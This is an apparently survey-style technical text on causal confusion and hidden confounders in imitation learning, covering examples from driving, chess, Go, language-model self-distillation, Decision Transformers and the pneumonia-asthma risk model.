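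Stored demonstrations cannot replace the expert here. If a record starts with the expert opening box 1 and the model draws box 2, the record does not show what would have happened after opening box 2. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 does not help, because the prize was in box 2 in all of those records. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would be true even of a dataset containing every possible sequence. They left imitation from such records alone as an open problem, which would require assumptions about the hidden variable. The expert's labels resemble those in DAgger, an algorithm that asks an expert what to do in the situations a learner reaches. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when there is a hidden variable, even a perfect predictor needs the labels.

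Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a correction that needs no expert. In their example, a trader knows whether a stock is about to rise, so every trade makes a profit. A model trained on those trades without the trader's knowledge predicts that any trade will be profitable. If the model then trades for itself, half of its trades lose money, and retraining on those results breaks the link between trading and profit. Douglas and colleagues proved that, in their setting, repeated retraining eliminates the delusion that every trade is profitable. The correction requires real losses or a simulator accurate enough to produce them.

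Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the hidden variable is the skill of the person acting. In a three-round card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and a diamond followed by any heart loses. The records come from people playing at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, so two thirds of all wins begin with a heart. A model asked to continue as a winner would therefore open with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would follow an opening diamond with the other two. The opening diamond is a spurious cue for losing, because the later plays lost those games. Under their retraining formula, the model's chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

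For a language model, the words a user types are observations and the words the model generates are actions. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that cannot identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That name then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. People who name an author usually know who it was, so a good predictor of human text will continue as if Maxwell wrote the paper. A larger model trained on more of the same text would do this too, because continuing this way accurately predicts what people write.

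It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ortega and colleagues expect a small effect wherever the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway, as a long and informative conversation might. Developers also commonly train language models further on the models' own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues argue should reduce both errors. Their demonstrations used small models and simple games.

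### When an expert's performance can be matched

A missing variable is sometimes harmless. Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly when, for a single decision and a known causal diagram. Let X be the action and Y the outcome that measures success, which the records do not include. The expert's performance is imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that produces the same distribution of Y as the expert's, in every causal model that fits the diagram. A learner that sees everything the expert acted on can always achieve this by cloning. When it sees less, Zhang and colleagues' test goes as follows:

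1. Delete every arrow that leaves X.
2. Look for a set of the learner's inputs that blocks all the remaining paths between X and Y.
3. If such a set **Z** exists, the policy P(x | **z**) matches the expert. If none exists, no policy is guaranteed to.

Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the path's arrows on both sides point into that variable. In that case, holding it fixed opens the path.

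In their highway example, the drone footage shows the cars' speeds and positions (Z) but not the tail light (L), and the driver chooses an acceleration X using both. These two diagrams differ by one arrow:

- Fails: Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, X → Y, **L → Y**
- Passes: Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, X → Y

In the failing diagram, the path X ← L → Y survives step 1, and the learner has no input that blocks it. In the passing diagram, every surviving path runs through Z. The driver still looks at the light there, but the light doesn't affect how well a given acceleration turns out, so a learner that accelerates as often as drivers do at each speed gets the same results without seeing it. The two boxes fail the test because of the path a ← θ → o.

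Zhang and colleagues give a version of the failing case in which every variable is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when Z and the light, L, are equal and 0 when they differ, and the expert always chooses correctly. Given Z alone, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every policy based only on Z succeeds half the time, including a perfect clone of the recorded behaviour.

Extra inputs can also make the learner's imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated a setting where Z alone passes the test, then added the braking of a car on the left as a second input. The tail light and the weather both influence that braking, and the weather also affects the outcome. Once the learner uses the braking, the light and the weather become correlated, which opens a path from X to Y. The learner that used only Z reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018, while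 the one that used both inputs had a distance of 0.2937.

Imitation sometimes works even in cases that fail the test, because the causal diagram leaves out the actual probabilities. In one such example from Zhang and colleagues, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does anyone who always takes one particular action. The learner can work this out because the records include a variable through which the action has its whole effect. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) later extended the test with a complete criterion for series of decisions, and *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extended it to variables that matter only in certain contexts. All of this requires someone to supply the causal diagram, which often cannot be determined from records of behaviour.

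### How errors feed back into later inputs

An imitator's mistakes also change its later inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver's previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If a learner that relies on this correlation brakes once by mistake, its previous action becomes "brake", so it keeps braking.

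Suppose a task has T steps, and a learner errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert encountered. If the learner recovers after each error, it makes about Tε errors. If it cannot recover from an error, one at step t can cause up to T − t more, and the total grows in proportion to T²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bounds are 0.1 errors and 100 errors.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes according to what it takes to avoid the quadratic growth.

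| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the situations the learner reaches? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Stored demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | A live expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, the error bound for plain cloning grows with TCε, where C is the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert does. If the learner skids 20 times as often as the expert, C is at least 20. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, which runs the learner in a simulator to find which situations it reaches. One version then gives more weight to the demonstrations from those situations, retrains the learner and repeats. This brings the error back to the order of Tε if the ratios are estimated well.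 In the hard regime, the learner reaches situations the expert never visits, so C is infinite and there are no demonstrations from those situations to reweight.

Hidden information generally rules out the easy regime, since a model cannot represent a policy that depends on information missing from its input. If the two-box game allowed a second pick, it would belong to the hard regime, because the expert never found a frog and the records therefore contain no example of what to do after finding one.

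Spencer and colleagues also dispute that causal confusion, as de Haan and colleagues described it, is a causal problem. In the experiments they examined, the records contained every relevant variable, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They blame limited data and models that cannot represent the expert's policy. The argument seems right, but it depends on the data covering every combination, and some combinations never occur when a dashboard light always matches the brake.

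They also found that standard simulated tasks are too easy to settle the matter. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a running task, against the expert's 4,487. Its weakest result among the tasks they list was on Ant, a four-legged walker, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186.

Later theory suggests that the easy regime is even easier than it first appeared. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the −log π(a | o) penalty, assuming that the model can represent the expert, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one policy serves for all steps. Under these assumptions, a task ten times longer, with rewards at every step, needs about ten times as many demonstrations, not the hundred times that the older analysis implied. A live expert also brings no general advantage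 under these assumptions.

Error can grow with sequence length when the model cannot represent its source. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a form of behavioural cloning, and they mention hidden observations and privileged information as reasons an imitator in robotics can fall short of its source. They measure the distance between the model's and the source's distributions over whole sequences. For sequences of T tokens, ordinary training can pick a model whose squared distance is of the order of Tε², up to a constant ceiling, even if some available model has a squared distance of at most ε². In the worst case, every training objective that adds up a penalty per token has this growth in error. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but it is impractical to compute and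 can only come close to the best available model, which still lacks the information that only the expert had.

### Past observations as instruments

Without a live expert or a simulator, an imitator can still make progress if the hidden variables behave in certain ways. Shao and colleagues separate two kinds of hidden confounder, using airline tickets as an example. Pricing experts know about seasons and events that the dataset leaves out. Fluctuating operating costs also move the final price, but the experts do not know them when they set their margins. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

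a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t°) + u_t^ε,

where s_t is the recorded state, u_t° is what only the expert sees, and u_t^ε is noise that nobody sees.

The noise causes trouble because it affects the state as well as the action. A clone then uses the state to predict the noise and attributes the result to the expert. As a minimal case, let the expert's rule be a = s, so that the records contain a = s + u. Let the same noise shift the state, s = z + u, where z was already fixed some time earlier and is independent of u. If z and u have equal variance, an ordinary regression of a on s finds a slope of

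1 + Cov(u, s) / Var(s) = 1 + ½ = 1.5,

and the clone overreacts by half.

The variable z is an instrument, meaning that it affects the state, is independent of the noise, and influences the action only through the state. We can therefore recover the expert's true rule by dividing the change in a that goes with z by the change in s that goes with z, which gives Cov(a, z) / Cov(s, z) = 1.

Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, as the instrument. Noise from so long ago should have nothing to do with the noise now, while the old history still helps to predict the current state. They look for a policy π_h, based on the full history h_t, that satisfies

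E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model that starts from h_{t−k} and generates what might have happened over the next k steps. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, in which the noise no longer links the state to the action. The history also partly corrects for the other confounder, the season, because it contains clues to what the season is. The policy is trained to match the expert's average action given those clues.

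The method assumes that noise k steps apart is independent and that noise adds to the action rather than, for example, multiplying it. The user must also know k or an upper limit for it, and generally cannot confirm either from the data. Shao and colleagues warn that the additive assumption often fails in healthcare. Choosing a large k to be safe weakens the instrument, because older history predicts the present less well.

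They bound the learner's loss in performance relative to the expert by T²(cεν + 2δ), where ε is the remaining training error, ν grows as the instrument weakens, c describes the noise, and δ measures how much of what the expert saw can't be inferred from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The instruments also don't correct the two-box mistake. The history includes past actions, which the expert chose in the demonstrations but the learner chooses in use, so the policy can still misread them when the states reveal little about u_t°.

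In a simulated ticket market with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, plain cloning earned little more than a random policy, even when given the full history. A method that handled only the unseen noise did better, and DML-IL came closest to the expert, though its lead had almost disappeared at k = 20. DML-IL also did best on three simulated walking and running tasks with a hidden target speed and wind-like noise. The researchers built both kinds of confounder into these environments, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real demonstrations meet those assumptions.

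### Language models that learn from a better-informed teacher

The problem has recently appeared in a new form in language-model training. In on-policy self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The student receives only a question and writes an answer. The teacher also receives a reference solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities throughout the student's answer. Although the teacher is not a person, it has more information than the student, and it labels the student's own attempts much as Ortega and colleagues recommend.

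Those labels do not give the student the missing information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best possible student reproduces the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. With two boxes, that means choosing each half the time. Further training cannot remove the remaining loss. Starting from partial answers that had gone wrong, a teacher with the correct solution recovered in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. When the teacher was given an unrelated solution instead, it recovered in 32% of cases, so its advantage came from the content of the correct solution.

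The effect on the student depends on the model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that privileged information lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) points to the teacher's style as a cause of the lower scores. A teacher that sees the solution writes briefly and expresses little doubt, and prompting it to reason at length and voice uncertainty only partly reverses this. This style goes with correct answers in the teacher's text because the teacher has seen the solution, but the student can copy the style without having the solution.

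A better-informed expert is therefore not always the best one to imitate. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained simulated walking robots to imitate experts that could see the full state of the simulation. Whether imitation beat ordinary trial-and-error learning depended on how randomly the hidden state changed. Training the expert with extra noise in its motors could produce a better imitator than training it for the exact target environment.

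## Case records from chess, Go and hospital care

People who teach machine learning often tell a story about an early chess program that learned from grandmaster games. When it played, it soon gave up its queen for a pawn. Grandmasters who sacrifice a queen usually win, so the program had learned to treat the sacrifice as a way of winning.

Retellings usually cite *Deep thinking* (2017), by Kasparov and Greengard, in which Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, reportedly credits the experiment to the British AI pioneer Donald Michie and colleagues. Collins (2017), in a review, describes the book as mainly a history of the contest between people and machines at chess. The retellings leave out the program's name, its training set and the moves of the game.

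Michie (1982) describes a different kind of machine learning in chess from the one in the story. A program called ID3 built a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to solve a difficult classification problem about chess positions. It learned by sampling from a look-up table of answers. The finished tree needed 2,500 words of computer memory, compared with 67,700 for the table. Because the training data did not include players' decisions to sacrifice pieces, the program could not have made the mistake in the story. Michie's group may have run another experiment that did go wrong, but for now the story is hearsay. The mechanism it describes is still sound, as a short numerical example can show.

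### The arithmetic of a queen sacrifice

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a collection of expert games contains 1,000,000 positions in which a player could give up the queen. The sacrifice is sound in 1,000 of them, and the experts play it in 900 of those. It is unsound in the other 999,000, and they play it in 100 of those.

| Type of position | Positions | Sacrifices | Wins after a sacrifice | Win rate |
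|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Unsound | 999,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 815 | 81.5% |

A learner that looks only at the bottom row sees a move that wins 81.5% of the time. If the experts win half the games in which they keep the queen, the sacrifice looks like an excellent idea. But a program that sacrificed in every position would win about 5.1% of the time:

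P(win | sacrifice) = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5% = 81.5%

P(win | do(sacrifice)) = 0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 5% ≈ 5.1%

Both lines use the same two win rates with different weights. Sound positions make up 90% of the positions in which experts sacrificed but only 0.1% of all positions. Splitting the record by type of position shows the error, because neither type has a win rate of 81.5%, and the win rate is 5% in 999 out of 1,000 positions.

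Even 5.1% is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the 100 unsound sacrifices are typical of the 999,000 unsound positions, but experts presumably sacrificed the queen where it looked most promising, so a random queen sacrifice would do worse.

Unlike the driver's horn or the trader's tip, the confounder here, the type of position, is visible on the board. A learner that can read the board well enough can separate the types of position itself. A learner would make the mistake only if it could detect the lost queen more easily than whether the attack will work. This is likely, because detecting the lost queen takes a count of the pieces, while judging the attack may take ten moves of calculation. Held-out games would not reveal the problem, because experts choose their sacrifices just as carefully in those games.

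The mistake also depends on how the learner uses the games. Behavioural cloning would almost never produce it. Experts in this example sacrifice in 1,000 of 1,000,000 positions, so a clone that could not tell the two types apart would give up its queen 0.1% of the time. Training the clone only on games the experts won would raise that to about 0.16%. A program would give up its queen at every opportunity only if it scored each move by how often that move preceded a win and then played the highest-scoring move.

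Developers can avoid the problem by having a strong chess engine score every legal move in a position, including moves that no expert would play. The training data then contain an estimate of each move's outcome that doesn't depend on who chose the move.

The way a chess database defines a sacrifice can also skew the data. According to the instructions for *Search for sacrifices* in ChessBase, a widely used database program, the search looks for play in which a side loses material but comes out ahead, so failed sacrifices don't count. If a researcher collected examples with a search that kept only winning sacrifices, the invented win rate of 81.5% would become 100%. Splitting by type of position would no longer help, because the losses would be missing from both rows.

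### How Kaufman filtered out temporary sacrifices

Grandmaster games also contain plenty of evidence that losing a queen is bad. Hartmann tested ten features of a chess position on 62,965 positions from such games and found that material (the total value of each side's pieces) best separated winners from losers. Measuring a piece's value from game records therefore requires keeping the cases where a player is simply behind and removing those where the player gave up material on purpose and is about to win it back.

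The chess master Larry Kaufman did this by hand in *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances* (1999). He started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players had international ratings of at least 2300. A database program then picked out games with a particular imbalance, such as a rook against a bishop. The imbalance had to last for three full moves (six turns counting both players), to exclude temporary imbalances caused by tactics.

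The three-move requirement removes queen sacrifices that force checkmate two moves later or win the queen back on the next move, but it keeps sacrifices whose benefit comes later. Kaufman admired a 1994 game in which Kasparov gave up a rook for a knight against Alexei Shirov in return for better-placed pieces. Such an imbalance can last well beyond three moves, and when the player who chose it wins, the rook looks less valuable than it is.

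Other rules dealt with other confounders. Stronger players might tend to end up on one side of an imbalance, so Kaufman compared players' results with what their ratings predicted instead of using raw scores. White has an advantage from moving first, so he calculated results separately for White and Black and averaged them. He also required at least three pawns to have left the board, because players who accept an imbalance in a standard opening presumably get something in return. By this method, a rook was worth 1¾ pawns more than a knight or an unpaired bishop, and having both bishops was worth an extra half pawn. Kaufman conceded that some bias remained but thought the restrictions removed enough of it.

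The three-move rule is suited to estimating what a lasting material advantage is worth. It would be a poor way to learn when to sacrifice, because it discards sacrifices based on what happened afterwards, especially those that work quickly. If 800 of the 815 winning sacrifices in the invented table ended the game or recovered the queen within three moves, and none of the losing ones did, the rule would leave 200 sacrifices with 15 wins (7.5%). A learner would then conclude that queen sacrifices hardly ever work.

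For a follow-up article in 2003, Kaufman stopped using the database. He changed the starting set-up of the pieces and had chess engines play the games out. This was an intervention, because no player had chosen to be a piece down on the judgment that the position allowed it.

### AlphaGo's memorised results

In Go, training on human games led to a different kind of learning error. The program, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two main kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests moves, and a value network predicts the winner from a given position.

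The first policy network learned by behavioural cloning from 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and it predicted the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions. The researchers also tried training the value network on human games. It learned to predict the final result from a position, with a win coded as +1 and a loss as −1, by minimising the mean squared error. That error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on the test games.

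Silver and colleagues attributed the gap to training on many positions from the same game. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. A Go game lasts around 150 moves, so 30 million positions come from about 200,000 games and contain only that many independent results. A network can do well on such data by matching a position to its game and outputting the memorised result.

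This is memorisation, a form of overfitting, and the gap between 0.19 and 0.37 reveals it. The gap can't show whether the network had also learned spurious cues. If, say, strong players on the server had favoured a certain harmless opening move, the network could have used that move to predict the winner, and its errors on the training and test games would have fallen together.

To stop the network from memorising games, the researchers had AlphaGo play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, so that each result appeared once. The new data differed from the old in both the number of independent results and the identity of the players. Taking one position per game made memorising a game useless, and self-play supplied 30 million games, far more than the human record contained. The error was then 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. This test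 error is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, which came from human games, but Silver and colleagues also checked the final network on positions from human expert games. It predicted their results more accurately than the usual method of playing each position out many times with a fast, simple policy.

Human games remained useful for choosing moves. The researchers trained a second policy network further through self-play, and it beat the first in more than 80% of their games. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used suggestions from the weaker network, which imitated people. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

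Later versions of AlphaGo depended less on people. Okun reported from the 2017 summit in Wuzhen, where AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and quotes Silver explaining that the program had become so strong that its own games were the best data available. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) mentions another defence against memorised results, which is to train one network to predict both moves and winners and give a low weight to errors about the winner.

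Self-play alone does not prevent memorisation. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns from its own games, found that the part of their network that predicts game results had been overfitting almost since the start of one long training run. The gap between training and test error kept growing after they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

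### Copying lucky winners

A program can also go wrong without confounders in its data or memorisation. Some developers train a model to predict the next action from the current situation and the final score, then enter a high score when they use it. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model, works this way. The developer is in effect asking what a player who went on to win would do next.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game with three actions to show what goes wrong. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, and one of them pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data come from a player who picks among the three actions at random with equal probability.

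Suppose the model is asked for a score of 1. In 300 recorded plays, the safe action produced that score 100 times and the gamble produced it 50 times. The gamble therefore accounts for a third of the successes, and the model gambles a third of the time. Its average score is

⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17,

although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. More data would only make the model surer of the one-third figure.

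This is a different mistake from the one in the queen story. Because the player chose at random, P(score of 1 | action) equals P(score of 1 | do(action)), and a learner that scored each action by its results would choose correctly. The model goes wrong because it uses P(action | score of 1), which depends on how often players tried an action as well as on how well it worked. It also doesn't account for how much is lost when the gamble fails, because those plays don't have a score of 1.

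Paster and colleagues proved when asking for an outcome is safe. Given unlimited data, a model trained in this way can reliably reach a goal z exactly when

P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, z),

where the s are states of the game and the a are actions. In words, learning that the player reached the goal must not change the odds of anything the game itself did. Winning at roulette fails this test, because among winners the ball always landed on the right number. In a game without chance, and with an opponent who always replies in the same way, any goal passes. Standard benchmarks for these methods have little randomness, which Paster and colleagues think kept the flaw hidden.

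Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the score a player got with the average score for that kind of play. It sorts the recorded games into clusters. A second network tries to predict the game's next state, and the training penalises any clustering that helps it, which keeps luck out of the clusters. ESPER computes each cluster's average score and trains the model to act on that average.

The researchers compared it with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action directly. They built three tests in which a perfect policy would average 1.0. The first was the gambling game. The second was Connect Four, with data that included a player who always dropped pieces in the rightmost column. The opponent had a 20% chance of failing to play there, so some wins depended on that lapse. The third was a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which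 new tiles appear at random.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain because Paster and colleagues list 0.8 in their results table but write elsewhere that the model never averaged more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of its games. The effect of extra data is clearer in 2048, where training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them brought ESPER closer to the requested scores but did not improve the Decision Transformer. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the game responds to actions, and its results can vary with the training settings.

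Chess has no built-in randomness, but a player can still get lucky when the opponent makes a mistake. A bad sacrifice wins if the opponent misses the refutation, and a model asked to continue like a winner can learn about that sacrifice only from games in which the opponent missed it.

### Asthma and the risk of dying of pneumonia

The best-documented case of this kind comes from a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and revisits one of the original datasets.

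Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death.

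Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used a rule based on this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had made these patients look safe.

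There need not be any confounder here. Asthma led to intensive care, and intensive care led to survival, so under the hospitals' usual practice asthma patients truly had better prospects. A forecast for a patient who would receive that care would have been correct, and held-out patients would have confirmed it, because their doctors had followed the same practice. To decide on admission, though, a hospital needs to know

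P(death | asthma, do(treat as outpatient)),

and hardly any asthma patient in the records had been treated that way. The link between asthma and survival would have broken once the model began to influence who got intensive care.

The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could fix the asthma problem in several ways, such as removing the feature or retraining without those patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers reasoned that the networks had certainly learned the asthma pattern because the less accurate rule learner had, though nobody had confirmed this by looking inside the networks. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight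 on the asthma feature from negative to positive, or to zero.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that was both accurate and readable. Their dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 features for each patient. The model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_ij is a grid for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Because the terms are added, a doctor can inspect each one on a graph. A term of −0.7, for instance, halves the odds of death whatever the other terms are. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Readability therefore did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

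The asthma term was again negative. The developers could set it to zero or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither correction comes from the data, which contain almost no evidence about asthma patients sent home, so the size of a redrawn term is a medical judgment. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one after training leaves the average predicted risk unchanged. If the developers instead deleted the asthma column and retrained, related features could partly replace it. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing correlated features changes the curves for those that remain.

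In the readable model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing the terms. The 1990s rule learner had found no rule about chest pain. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the original neural network had probably learned such patterns too, unnoticed. This supports the decision not to use the network, since correcting only the asthma pattern would have left other groups of patients at risk.

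Whether the unrepaired model is wrong depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the care patients actually receive, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer who used the repaired model would overestimate deaths among asthma patients.

The evidence for this case is mostly strong. One of the researchers who reported it worked on the original project, the dataset still exists, and researchers using a new method found the same pattern in it two decades later. The explanation has the weakest support, because the 46 features describe patients' histories, examinations and test results but not their treatment. The claim that intensive care produced the pattern therefore relies on what doctors knew about hospital practice. The researchers caught the rule before any trial, so no patients were harmed.

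### The tank detector

Much less evidence supports the most famous story in this field. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified held-out photographs perfectly but failed on new ones because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. All the original photographs with tanks had come from cloudy days, and all those without tanks from sunny days.

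*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects dozens of contradictory versions of the story. The tanks appear under clouds in some versions and in sunshine in others. In still others, the cue is the angle of the shadows, the way a laboratory developed the film, or the quality of spy photographs. Depending on the version, the network has to tell tanks from trees, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Tellers place the events anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. None of them gives a primary source, and several say the story may not be true.

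The essay traces the story's probable origin to a system that Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and mentioned no failure. The system is also unlikely to have learned the weather, because an early processing step removed the overall brightness of each picture. The essay suggests that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether such a network might be responding to something like the light, and that later tellers described this possibility as something that had happened.

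Stories with a known source can become inaccurate in the same way. A 2017 article described a network that had mistakenly learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures. But Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the network badly to see whether people would notice the flaw when shown an explanation of its decisions.

An anecdote can still be useful if it describes a mechanism that others can check. The queen story would illustrate the same point about weighting even if the program had never existed, and the tank story correctly illustrates that held-out pictures taken on the same days would not expose the cue. But neither story can establish that a cue caused a particular failure. For the tanks, that would require testing whether the network detected a tank in a photograph of an empty forest under cloud, and no version of the story includes that test.

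Anecdotes are an even worse guide to how often such failures happen, because people repeat the stories that make a good lesson and not the ones about tank detectors that worked. The tank essay says that biased datasets are a real problem but that the legend exaggerates it, and recommends using documented cases instead. The asthma rule is a documented case, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many of its other models contain something similar. The researchers found the rule only because their comparison included a method that happened to produce readable rules.

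## Experiments with agents that imitate

Researchers who study imitation in games and simulators can train the same network on the same demonstrations, with and without a suspected cue, and then let both versions act. Such a comparison was impossible for the asthma pattern, because nobody could rerun the hospital practice of the 1990s without it.

### An extra input that makes imitators worse

De Haan and colleagues introduced the dashboard light example with two imagined cars. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the car brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking with little error. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, but model A brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car has braked. Model A has more information but drives worse,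 which de Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

The experiments used a simpler version of the same cue. The light reveals whether the driver was already braking, so the researchers added the previous action to the input of five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the first two tasks, the previous action was included in the list of numbers the network received. In the Atari games, it appeared as a digit in a corner of the screen. For comparison, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with random noise in place of the previous action in the first two tasks and no digit on the screen in the Atari games.

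All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. Networks that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action as a digit on the screen predicted held-out actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

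The experts in these experiments were programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error, so the results did not show whether human demonstrations lead to the same failure. Later data suggest that they do. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained clones with and without a marker of the previous action. The clones with the marker scored lower in all 15 games, with losses ranging from nearly two thirds of the score in DemonAttack (734 to 263) to almost nothing in Freeway (22.4 to 22.1).

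De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result from Wang and colleagues in which nobody had planted a cue. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
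| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), but the network without history did better on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic imitation. The results fit that claim, although the table does not show what information the network used from the past positions.

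### Searching for the inputs the expert used

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to work out which inputs influenced the expert and hide the rest. In MountainCar with the added cue, there are three inputs: position, speed and previous action. Each either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2³ = 8 candidate causal graphs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ. The method works as follows:

1. Write each graph as a list G of n ones and zeros, with a one for every input that counts as a cause. The correct list for MountainCar is (1, 1, 0).
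2. Train a single network for all the graphs. For each training example, draw G at random, multiply the inputs X by it so that the excluded ones become zero, and have the network f predict the expert's action A from what remains and from G itself. Training minimises the average of ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A), where ⊙ means multiplying item by item.
3. Pick a graph, let its policy act for one episode, and record the total reward R.
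4. Fit the line R ≈ w·G + b to all the episodes so far. This gives one weight per input, which is high if policies that used the input earned more.
5. Draw the next graph with probability proportional to exp(w·G), and return to step 3. At the end, keep the most probable graph.

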